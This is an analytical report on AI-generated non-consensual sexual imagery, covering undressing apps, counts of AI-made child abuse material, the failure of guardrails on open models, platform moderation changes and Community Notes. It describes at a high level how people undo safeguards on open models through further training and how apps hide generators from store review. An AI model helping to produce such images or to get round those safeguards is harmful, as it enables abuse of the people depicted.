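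Lawmakers have also treated non-consensual sexual images more strictly than other AI media. The United States bans such images, including AI forgeries, but Congress has left other AI images largely to the states, which have turned to measures such as disclosure rules (Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*). The EU requires labels on deepfakes in general but bans systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery.

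Hidden marks can still help victims of sexual deepfakes. A C2PA record or a SynthID signal can show that a picture is fake and which company's tool made it, and the victim can take this evidence to a platform, the police or a court. But by then other people may have copies, whereas a refusal would have stopped that tool from making the picture.

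## Undressing apps and open models without guardrails

Someone whose request ChatGPT or Gemini refuses can still try an undressing app or run an open-weight model at home. The guardrail therefore reduces total harm only if some of the people refused give up or do less damage with the other tool.

### The size of the undressing trade

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies online abuse and extremism, made one of the broadest recent counts of undressing sites. Its *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites where people could upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexualised picture or video. Together the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026, although a person who visited several sites was probably counted once for each.

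Traffic figures also depend on what counts as an undressing site. ISD included face-swap and photo-editing sites that lacked safeguards, and the ten busiest sites it counted had about 54 million visits a month. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported just over 10 million visits to ten of the top undressing sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how many people set out to undress someone with AI.

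Most of the sites in ISD's survey offer a few free pictures and then charge, sometimes as little as $1 a picture. Of the 163 that loaded from a British connection on 1 April 2026, only two checked that users were adults.

Revenue estimates for the undressing economy differ a hundredfold. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind these images, cites an Indicator estimate of more than $36 million. The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, gives $3.9 billion in revenue and 5.5 billion downloads for 135 phone apps in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). That figure includes everything the apps earned, and the group found some of them by searching for general terms such as "AI photo editor", so much of the money may have come from ordinary photo editing. One undressing site claims to have paid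 more than $2.6 million to people who sent it customers, at rates of up to 40% of sales. If so, those customers spent at least $6.5 million, which suggests that the whole trade is worth tens of millions of dollars rather than billions.

### Victims and the Internet Watch Foundation's counts

In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The rate among teenagers may be higher. Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* cites a Thorn survey in which 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been targeted with deepfake nudes, and a UNICEF estimate of up to 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries. Surveys miss victims who don't know the pictures exist. It is less clear how many teenagers have made such pictures, though schools have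 reported pupils using undressing apps on classmates, mostly girls.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose to 3,443, from 13 in 2024 according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). If these counts are comparable, still images fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, so the main change was a shift from still images to video. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, reports that 65% of the AI-made videos were in the worst category under British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

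A third IWF figure, the number of reports containing AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery, rose by 154%, from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025 (*Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). One report can cover many pictures, so this number grew much faster than the count of images and videos. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds in 2025, so AI-made material appeared in fewer than one in 600. The true share is probably higher, because analysts may mistake a realistic fake for a photograph, and they never see material that offenders make and keep to themselves.

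### Why filters fail on open models

Users can run an open-weight model without its filters, so its developer has to rely on safeguards inside the model, such as removing sexual pictures from the training data. Other people can undo these safeguards by training the model further.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 model versions on two popular model-sharing sites that someone had adapted to depict a particular real person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women. Many had labels or descriptions suggesting they were for making sexual pictures, which the sites' terms prohibited, though some had other uses.

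Open models also account for much of what abusers post. For *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), Cui, Wu and Zhang collected 24,105 sexual fakes from one anonymous forum over 41 days in early 2026. Detection software attributed 66.5% of the videos to one open model, whose developer had said it filtered inappropriate material out of the training data. Another family of open models accounted for 42.4% of the fully generated images.

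Withdrawing a harmful open model has little effect once people have copies, because the developer cannot change those copies. OpenAI, by contrast, could tighten Sora's rules for everyone overnight. Of the adapted sexual models that forum members shared, 63% had been deleted from their original host at least once but were still available elsewhere.

Cui and colleagues describe a shift from celebrities to ordinary people, who made up 55.8% of targets on the forum compared with 4.7% in earlier research. That comparison exaggerates the change, because the site studied in the earlier research allowed only celebrities. About three-quarters of the forum's requests were for pictures of people who weren't celebrities, which is better evidence of what people want without such a rule.

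### Adverts, search, hosting and payment

Meta prohibits adverts for undressing apps. In June 2025 it sued a company behind a network of them and announced new enforcement measures. Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* says Indicator's reporting contributed to that decision. The adverts continued, and between 10 September and early December Indicator found at least 9,156 on Facebook and Instagram for 11 tools, bringing its total for the year to more than 25,000. ISD found one advert that had appeared over 600 times between April and July. Meta removed some copies, but others seem to have run for months.

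Adverts matter most to the smaller services, while the largest rely more on adult websites and repeat customers, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifires*. Display adverts brought only 2.7% of the visits to the ten busiest sites in ISD's study, and social media brought 3.6%. Even so, that was about 10 million visits in three months. YouTube sent the most visitors of any social platform, at 1.8 million, followed by X at 1.3 million, although both prohibit links to harmful sites. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes a network of about 45,000 X accounts that were probably automated, and ISD reports that they promoted one undressing service.

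Search engines brought a quarter of the visits. ISD found links to undressing apps on the first page of results from Google, Bing and Yahoo. It then asked six chatbots, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, for a list of such apps, and all refused. Google and Microsoft therefore had guardrails that stopped their chatbots from giving out information their search engines readily supplied.

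The sites rely on other companies' services. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 sites in July 2025 and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, while 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Many sites display the logos of card companies and payment services, but ISD found that some card payments go through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it hard for banks to notice what the payments are for. ISD saw no evidence that the payment and hosting companies knew about this use of their services, though ignorance is a weaker excuse now that researchers have published the figures.

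### Checks of the Apple and Google stores

Both stores ban undressing apps. Google's rules, as quoted by 9to5Mac, prohibit apps that claim to undress people, "even if labeled as prank or entertainment apps". Researchers checked the stores repeatedly in 2026.

| Month | Who checked | What they found | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project | 55 undressing apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store | Removed most of them |
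| April | Tech Transparency Project | About 40% of the apps in its search results could show women nude or barely dressed | Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven |
| June | ISD | No results for the search terms that had found such apps in March | – |
| October | Tech Transparency Project | 135 apps available to accounts registered to a 13-year-old | Apple tightened its rules; Google suspended apps and restricted search terms |
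| November | *WIRED* | A network of more than 400 apps and web domains with a hidden deepfake generator | Apple removed 19 apps |

Apple's and Google's app stores were also promoting the apps. In April, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) found that the stores' adverts and search suggestions sometimes led users straight to them. IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reported the April removals. In July, the San Francisco city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026).

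The June and October results appear to conflict because the researchers searched differently. By October both stores blocked the most explicit search terms, and the Tech Transparency Project also found apps using ordinary ones. Blocking a term makes apps harder to find with that term but doesn't remove them from the store. The project tested each app with AI-generated photos of women who don't exist, so it measured what the apps could do rather than relying on their descriptions.

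Parental controls did not affect whether the test accounts could get undressing apps. Both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own products, so an undressing app can be rated suitable for a 13-year-old. Apps that Apple and Google removed during the investigation kept working on phones that already had them.

Apple blames developers who add the forbidden function after its review, and the November case partly supports that. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026), a summary of the *WIRED* investigation, describes apps that presented themselves as pet-portrait makers or workout coaches and showed the sexual version only to some users. Facebook and Instagram had carried adverts for them, and Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025. But hidden functions can't explain the dozens of apps that the Tech Transparency Project found just by downloading them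 and uploading a photo.

### "They will only go elsewhere"

A strict guardrail on ChatGPT or Grok may seem pointless if anyone can find an undressing app within minutes. This displacement argument holds only if the people a product refuses want the picture enough to keep looking, they can find and use a substitute, and the substitute does as much harm.

The second premise is largely true, because undressing sites are cheap and easy to find. The best evidence on the first comes from the closure of a major site for sexual deepfakes in May 2025, after a service provider withdrew. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies what happened next on three other forums. For each forum, it combines other kinds of pornography into a weighted average that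 tracked the deepfake section before the closure, then uses that average to predict how the section would otherwise have developed.

Activity rose above the prediction on all three forums. On one, the deepfake section averaged 737 more posts and 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, though the increase began in March, before the site closed. The results are good evidence that the closure and the new law did not reduce deepfake posting on the surviving forums. They are weaker evidence that people moved there, because of that early start and because better AI tools could have raised the number of deepfakes without affecting other pornography. The method would attribute that growth to the closure.

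The increase in posts is also too large for displacement alone to explain. The closed site had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or about 134 a week. The increase on that one forum was more than five times that weekly average. Unless the closed site had become far busier towards the end, most of the increase must have come from new activity rather than its former members.

People who post on deepfake forums are among the most committed abusers, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what people in general do when a mainstream chatbot refuses them. Even on the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, many people depended on others to make the pictures. They posted 16,876 requests, and the researchers could match only 22.6% to a result. The true share that got a result is likely to be higher, because the face-matching software missed some replies. Thousands of people were still asking strangers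 for help even though undressing sites already offered free trials, so a lack of skill, money or knowledge evidently still stops some of them, at least for a while.

Small differences in effort seem to have a large effect on how many sexual fakes people make. Fontana and colleagues note that making and spreading one used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photo, generating the picture and posting it somewhere. Grok on X combined them into one public reply. Undressing sites had been available for years, yet it took Grok to produce at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in nine days. Some Grok users had surely tried undressing sites before, but those casually imitating others are the most likely to stop when a product refuses.

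Requests to Grok fell after the January restrictions. ISD counted about 33,000 posts in February asking it to change a woman's clothes or appearance, and about 15,000 in March, compared with more than 428,000 over the five months from November. The trend may have faded, or some users may have moved to undressing sites. ISD's traffic figures don't show which, because they are averages for December to March. A proper test would compare weekly traffic to those sites before and after the restrictions.

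The third premise is weakest when the abuse is public. ISD found that many people who requested pictures wanted to humiliate the woman in front of others. An undressing app can produce a more explicit picture than Grok usually posted, but it doesn't post it under her own photo for her followers to see. The user has to do that separately, which gives the platform another chance to stop it.

The displacement argument also has some merit because the images differ in severity. Many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis, whereas undressing apps make nudes. If a guardrail prevents a thousand bikini pictures but sends ten men to undressing apps, the number of victims falls sharply while the worst abuse continues. Mainstream guardrails are therefore likely to reduce the total amount of abuse more than they reduce the most serious abuse.

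The number of people who go elsewhere also depends on how easy other companies make it to reach these sites. Nearly half the visits to the ten busiest sites ISD studied came through search engines, links on other websites, adverts or social media. Operators can quickly replace a lost web address or host, and many run several sites at once, so ISD expects takedowns to achieve little unless providers coordinate. Committed users would probably follow a site to its new address, but a teenager who saw an advert on Instagram might never have looked for such a site otherwise.

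## How platforms' content rules have changed

Most abusive images that get past a generator's filters, or come from an open model, reach an audience only when someone posts them, and whether they stay up depends on the platform's content rules. Since late 2022, X, YouTube and Meta have loosened their rules on false claims, so a fake photo of election fraud is more likely to stay up than it was in 2021. X and Meta have also loosened their rules on insults. Over the same period, the large platforms tightened many of their rules on sexual deepfakes, scams and child safety, which should make a fake nude less likely to stay up.

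### X

Twitter used to label or remove false claims about COVID-19 and had suspended more than 11,000 accounts for making them. It stopped enforcing that rule on 23 November 2022, four weeks after Musk bought the company. It announced the change only in a line on its website and gave no reason.

The same day, Musk asked users to vote on an amnesty for suspended accounts that had not broken the law or sent "egregious spam". About 72% of some 3.2 million votes were in favour, and he promised to start the following week. In October he had said he would reinstate nobody until a council with diverse views had met, but he never set one up.

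In April 2023 Twitter (now X) dropped its explicit ban on deliberately calling transgender people by their former names or the wrong gender. It also began limiting the reach of some hateful posts that it might previously have removed, a policy it called "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach". Later that year it allowed political advertising again and removed the option for Americans to report election disinformation. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* cites the campaign group Free Press, which counted 17 policies against hate, harassment and misinformation that X, Meta and YouTube eliminated in the year to November 2023. Free Press counted a small change to a setting the same as the end of a ban.

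Twitter had also signed the EU's code of practice on disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments to stop false stories from earning advertising money, label political adverts and work with fact-checkers. Twitter left in May 2023. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner in charge, announced the departure and warned that legal duties would still apply. The EU brought the code under its Digital Services Act in July 2025, but platforms can still choose whether to sign it.

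Other firms backed away from parts of the code. In January 2025, Google told the European Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos. Meta (2026) said in its report on the code for the second half of 2025 that it was still evaluating which of its practices would continue to apply after the changes it announced in January 2025.

### YouTube

In December 2020 YouTube began removing videos that falsely claimed widespread fraud had changed the result of a US presidential election. It ended that rule on 2 June 2023, after removing tens of thousands of videos. In *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023), YouTube wrote that the rule curbed some misinformation but could also limit political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence". It published no evidence for this judgement. YouTube kept its bans on misleading people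 about when, where or how to vote and on false claims that could discourage voting.

In December 2024, YouTube loosened its moderation rules without announcing it. According to the *New York Times*, it told moderators to leave up videos in the public interest if no more than half of the content broke its rules. The previous limit was a quarter. The exception covers subjects such as elections, race, gender and immigration. YouTube said it updates its guidance regularly and wants to protect free expression. It also retired its separate rules on COVID-19 that month.

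In September 2025 Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told the House Judiciary Committee that creators banned under the platform's old COVID-19 and election rules could return. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reports that Alphabet's lawyers attributed the decision to its commitment to free speech. In October YouTube opened a scheme that lets creators apply for a new channel a year after losing the old one, but they don't automatically get their old videos or subscribers back.

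Jim Jordan, the committee's Republican chairman, also announced that YouTube would never use outside "so-called 'fact-checkers' to censor speech", according to PPC Land. That promise changed little, because YouTube had never run a programme like Meta's, which used outside fact-checkers' verdicts to label posts and reduce their reach.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's changes in a video on 7 January 2025.

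| Subject | Rule before | Rule after | Meta's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in the US | Fact-checkers rate posts, and Meta labels false ones and shows them to fewer people | Users add notes, which do not affect reach | Fact-checkers were politically biased |
| Insults | Nobody may call people mentally ill because of a protected characteristic | An exception covers gender and sexual orientation | The rules were out of touch with mainstream debate |
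| Less severe violations | Software searches for them | Meta usually waits for a user's report | Software made too many mistakes |
| Political posts | Meta recommends fewer of them | Meta recommends them again | Users wanted to see them |

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) accused governments and established media of pushing "to censor more and more" and called the recent elections a cultural turning point. In *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*, Ortutay (2025) reported the elections as a catalyst for Meta's rule changes.

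Meta began to retreat on false claims before it dropped its fact-checkers in the United States. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that Zuckerberg had already stopped the company from limiting the reach of suspected hoaxes while they awaited a fact-check. Once the fact-checkers were gone, Meta had no verdicts to base such limits on in the United States.

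In *Community Notes PAO*, its June 2026 reply to the Oversight Board, Meta says it still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. A picture giving a false polling date could break that rule, but a fabricated photo of a candidate in handcuffs probably would not.

In March 2026 Meta also changed its rules on QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose movement of militant antifascists. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company will remove content about either movement when it appears with signs of a threat.

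On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing user-written notes in 16 Latin American countries, a step towards ending fact-checking there. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board objected the next day, pointing out that notes often rely on the work of fact-checkers. In March the Board had advised Meta to leave out countries with repressive governments until it could show that it protected note writers. The test includes Nicaragua and Venezuela. Meta isn't publishing notes there yet, but it is inviting people to sign up, and a record of who signed up could endanger them.

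### TikTok and LinkedIn

TikTok's ownership has changed more than its rules. In January 2026 a joint venture took over its American business, with Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each holding 15% and TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, keeping 19.9%. The venture has authority over moderation policy for American users. Within days of the takeover, some users accused TikTok of suppressing videos about immigration raids. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre.

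In July 2025, TikTok introduced user-written notes, called Footnotes, in the United States. Unlike Meta, it presented them as an addition to professional fact-checking. That month, LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, removed misgendering from its examples of hateful content, though it said its harassment rules still covered misgendering.

### How Community Notes picks notes

Twitter, now X, began testing a system of user notes in 2021 and extended it worldwide in December 2022 as Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes for posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. Meta's version works similarly and started from X's published code. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, each note must link to a source, and volunteers have to rate ten notes before their ratings count.

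A majority of helpful ratings is not enough to publish a note, because one political camp could then outvote the other. X instead looks for approval that the raters' viewpoints don't explain. Its basic formula predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The average across all ratings is μ, and i_u reflects how generous the rater usually is. The viewpoint scores f_u and f_n have the same sign when the rater tends to like notes of that kind. The term i_n measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, and X normally shows a note if i_n reaches about 0.40.

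Suppose μ is 0.5 and the raters fall into two camps with viewpoint scores of +1 and −1. If everyone in the first camp finds a note helpful and everyone in the second does not, an f_n of 0.5 explains the split completely and i_n is 0. X would not show the note even if the first camp supplied nine-tenths of the ratings. If 90% of each camp finds a note helpful, viewpoint explains nothing, i_n is 0.4 and X shows it. (This leaves out differences in generosity and a correction that pulls scores based on few ratings towards zero.)

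The system calculates viewpoint scores from past ratings, so nobody has to label raters as left or right. But agreement is only an indirect sign of accuracy. Both camps may approve an incorrect note because they share the mistake, and a correct note may fail because it contradicts something one camp firmly believes.

The basic formula also assumes that one line of disagreement matters most. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that this may not hold where people are divided by religion, language, ethnicity and caste at once. Two rival parties from the same ethnic majority could agree on a note that misrepresents a minority, and the software would count their agreement as a sign of quality.

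### Coverage, speed and effect of notes

Few proposed Community Notes are published. In September 2025 Meta's head of information security, Guy Rosen, reported that more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes, 6% of which had been published, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* (2025). That is about 900 published notes in five months. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites research finding that on X, about 11.5% of proposed notes are published, and the most active tenth of contributors write about 58% of them.

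A year later, Meta said it was attaching twice as many notes a day in the United States as it had fact-checks. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time.

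Both figures can be right, because volunteers may be writing many notes on subjects that AFP doesn't cover. Even so, Meta's count overstates what the company has gained. Meta used to reduce the reach of posts with fact-check labels, but a note doesn't affect how many people see a post.

Notes are also slow to appear. In comments to the Oversight Board, LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, put the average delay on X at 14 days. A few very late notes can raise an average, so a typical note may appear much sooner, and the network has an interest in the survival of fact-checking. Delays matter most when events move fast. The think tank Demos found that X's notes were largely invisible to users during the 2024 riots in Britain and failed to counter the falsehoods fuelling the disorder, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

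Once a note appears on a post, it seems to limit the post's spread. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system's first four years, cites a fall of nearly 50% in reposts and over 30% in replies and quotes. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) reports that notes reduce reposting on both sides of politics. But an analysis cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* found that introducing the system did not significantly reduce overall engagement with misleading posts.

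Delay and low coverage can explain the difference. If a post gets 80% of its reposts before the note appears, halving the remaining reposts reduces the total by 10%. If only one misleading post in five gets a note, as in Mantzarlis' figures for X, the reduction across all misleading posts is about 2%, which a study could easily miss.

Community fact-checking notes don't seem to make the users they correct post fewer falsehoods later. Some users retract a post after it receives a note, according to work cited in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no measurable fall in their later misleading posts.

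Community Notes depends on unpaid raters. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) argues that raters' aversion to effort could undermine the system. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a small group of very active raters can affect whether a note keeps its status.

Meta can copy a note on a misleading picture to identical or nearly identical posts if contributors agree, which is one advantage over a written correction published elsewhere. Notes are no more useful than labels for dealing with fake nudes.

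### Meta's own figures

Meta publishes estimates of prevalence, the share of views that go to posts breaking a given rule. It has repeatedly reported that prevalence stayed about the same in most policy areas after January 2025. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
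| Early 2025 | 0.09% | More people shared such content, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which affected how they labelled samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Changes to detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives the first two figures, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the explanation for the third quarter. Prevalence in mid-2026 was about three times what it was before the changes. Part of that rise comes from the new way of labelling samples, so the true increase is unknown. Meta said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to measure prevalence, which makes later figures even harder to compare with earlier ones.

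Meta's stable prevalence figures are weak evidence that users see no more insults than before. Meta counts only posts that break its current rules, and it narrowed those rules in January 2025. Views of a post calling gay people mentally ill counted as violations in 2024 but no longer do. Prevalence is also an average over everyone's views, so it can stay flat while a small group receives far more abuse. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a 2025 user survey's organisers similarly objected that Meta's report did not reflect users' experience of targeted hate.

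The evidence that Meta makes fewer mistakes is better. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims that wrongful enforcement in the United States fell by more than 75%. Social Media Today objected that a company will make fewer mistakes simply by removing less. Meta's software removed about half as much harmful content in the six months after the change as in the six months before, according to figures that CCDH took from Meta's reports. If total removals halved while mistakes fell by three-quarters, the share of removals that were mistaken would also have halved, so fewer removals would explain only part of the improvement.

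Other figures suggest a smaller gain. When Meta announced the changes, it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of enforcement actions that were correct worldwide at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which leaves about one mistake in every 11 or 12 actions. Meta has also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. With hundreds of billions of posts, that could still mean more than a hundred million mistakes.

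### Outside counts of abuse

CCDH made the largest independent comparison of Facebook before and after the changes. It used language models to classify nearly 8 million comments aimed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives. The rates in this table are calculated from the counts reported in Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026).

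| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | | |

Threats rose fourfold because people posted two and a half times as many comments and the share containing a threat rose by about two-thirds. Bullying and harassment grew only as fast as comments overall. Threats against President Trump rose from 800 to 1,900, slightly slower than comments overall.

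For a politician reading the comments, the number of threats matters more than the rate. Meta's changes may also have caused part of the growth in comments, since the company had begun recommending political posts again. But the later period included the first months of Trump's second term, when people had more to argue about. To separate these causes, researchers would need comments on the same politicians from a platform whose rules had not changed.

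CCDH reported that its labels were about 79% accurate, so many were wrong. If the errors were equally common in both periods, the comparison would still be roughly right. The increase could be exaggerated if CCDH collected all the comments at once, because Meta and the politicians' staff would have had longer to delete the older ones. Meta disputed the conclusions and said its own data showed that hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025.

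The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, analysed 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress and found a nearly fivefold rise in antisemitic comments, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). The data start on 1 January 2025, six days before Meta announced its new rules, so there is almost no earlier period to compare against.

CCDH predicted in early 2025 that the changes could lead to 277 million more harmful posts a year, according to NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. In its later figures, automatic removals over six months fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, a rate of about 36 million fewer a year. The prediction looks far too high, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of content.

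The most useful study of X is *X under Musk's leadership* (2025), by Hickey and colleagues. They found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher from shortly before Musk bought the platform until at least May 2023 than earlier in 2022. Because the rise began before the purchase, they could not attribute it to any particular policy. The amnesty, the job cuts and the arrival of users who liked the new owner also came too close together for a simple before-and-after comparison to separate their effects.

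### Where the rules became stricter

TikTok banned realistic AI fakes of private individuals and of anyone under 18 in April 2023. Since June 2024, people have been able to ask YouTube to remove AI videos that imitate their face or voice, although YouTube considers whether a video is parody or concerns a public figure when deciding. Both platforms require users to disclose realistic AI content.

Meta's stricter enforcement covers some of the undressing apps whose adverts researchers kept finding. Meta removed over 344,000 such adverts from Facebook and Instagram between November 2025 and January 2026, and sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 companies. Indicator found far fewer adverts in an overlapping period, partly because only Meta can see every advert. Meta did not disclose how many people saw the adverts before it removed them.

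Meta also removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Such adverts often use deepfakes of celebrities. But the company had a financial reason to go slowly. Reuters reported in November 2025 that internal documents from late 2024 projected that about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad.

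Instagram began putting teenagers into more restricted accounts in September 2024. In August 2025, YouTube began estimating the ages of American users so that its protections for teenagers would also cover those who had given a false age.

Trust and safety workers told Platformer in 2025 that new laws in the United States and abroad had forced their companies to pay attention to child safety. Politicians of both American parties also support action against child abuse and fake nudes, so a firm risks little by removing such material, whereas any decision about a false claim of election fraud will anger one of the parties.

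### Whether the platforms had been removing too much

One argument for loosening the rules is that platforms were removing posts by mistake. If Meta's estimate was right, it was wrongly removing hundreds of thousands of posts on some days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, agreed that automated moderation had caused "all sorts of mistakes", including heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. EFF (2025) supported more freedom of expression whatever the platforms' political motives, but hoped Meta would loosen its rules uniformly, not just on the most contested American political topics.

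Supporters of looser rules also argue that the platforms had given in to governments. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressured Meta to censor COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. Alphabet's letter of September 2025 complained of similar pressure over videos that did not break YouTube's rules, calling it "unacceptable and wrong". As Lawfare points out, Alphabet also said it had resisted. Its letter is therefore poor evidence that YouTube removed videos because of the pressure, though it is good evidence that officials applied it.

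The committee's senior Democrat, Jamie Raskin, went further and compared the letter to a coerced confession. Raskin (2025) writes that none of the 20 Alphabet employees who testified to the committee described coercion by the Biden administration. Several of the answers he quotes are like "Not that I can recall", which is weaker than a denial. His stronger point is that YouTube began removing COVID-19 misinformation in February 2020 and extended its rules to vaccines that October, while Trump was president.

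### Pressure to remove less

Republicans used their own powers to push the platforms the other way. Jordan's House Judiciary Committee began issuing subpoenas to technology firms in February 2023, four months before YouTube dropped its rule on election claims. In October 2024 the committee demanded that Google explain why YouTube had removed an interview with an FBI whistleblower (House Judiciary Committee, 2024). In a book published in 2024, Trump threatened Zuckerberg with prison. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta's changes in January 2025 were a response to his threats, he said they "probably" were.

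Money and regulation were also involved. Meta agreed that month to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts. YouTube settled a similar case in September for $24.5 million. Raskin says $22 million of that was for Trump's planned White House ballroom. Warren, a Democratic senator, notes that the settlement came less than four weeks after Google received a favourable antitrust ruling, and that legal experts had thought Trump's case would probably fail. The timing raises suspicion of a bargain but doesn't prove there was one.

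By December 2025 the US government was pressuring the platforms' critics as well as the platforms. That month the State Department barred Breton and CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, from the United States, accusing them of working to censor Americans.

Politics does not fully explain these changes. YouTube changed its election rule while Biden was in office, and Musk had campaigned for looser rules before he owned a platform. Cost was also a motive, since fact-checkers and reviewers are expensive. Meta renewed its fact-checking contracts outside the United States for 2026 but reduced their funding, according to reports cited by the Oversight Board.

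The argument about mistakes is a good reason for Meta to demand more certainty before software deletes a post, but a weaker reason to end fact-checking, which normally labeled posts and reduced their reach without deleting them. It doesn't justify allowing people to call others mentally ill for being gay or transgender while still forbidding the same insult on grounds of religion, because that change concerned which insults Meta allows, not how accurately it enforces its rules.

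## How trust and safety staffing has changed

A platform's rules on fake nudes or false news work only if someone enforces them. Policy writers decide what counts as a violation. Engineers build the software that finds suspect posts, and investigators trace networks of abusive accounts and refer cases to the police. Reviewers, also called content moderators, judge individual posts, and most of them work for contractors. Meta, for instance, has paid companies such as Accenture for human moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

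Published staffing figures cover different groups of trust and safety workers. A total for "safety and security" can include all of them, while the reports that the EU requires cover only moderators. A firm could therefore dismiss most of its safety engineers without changing its EU figure.

### X after October 2022

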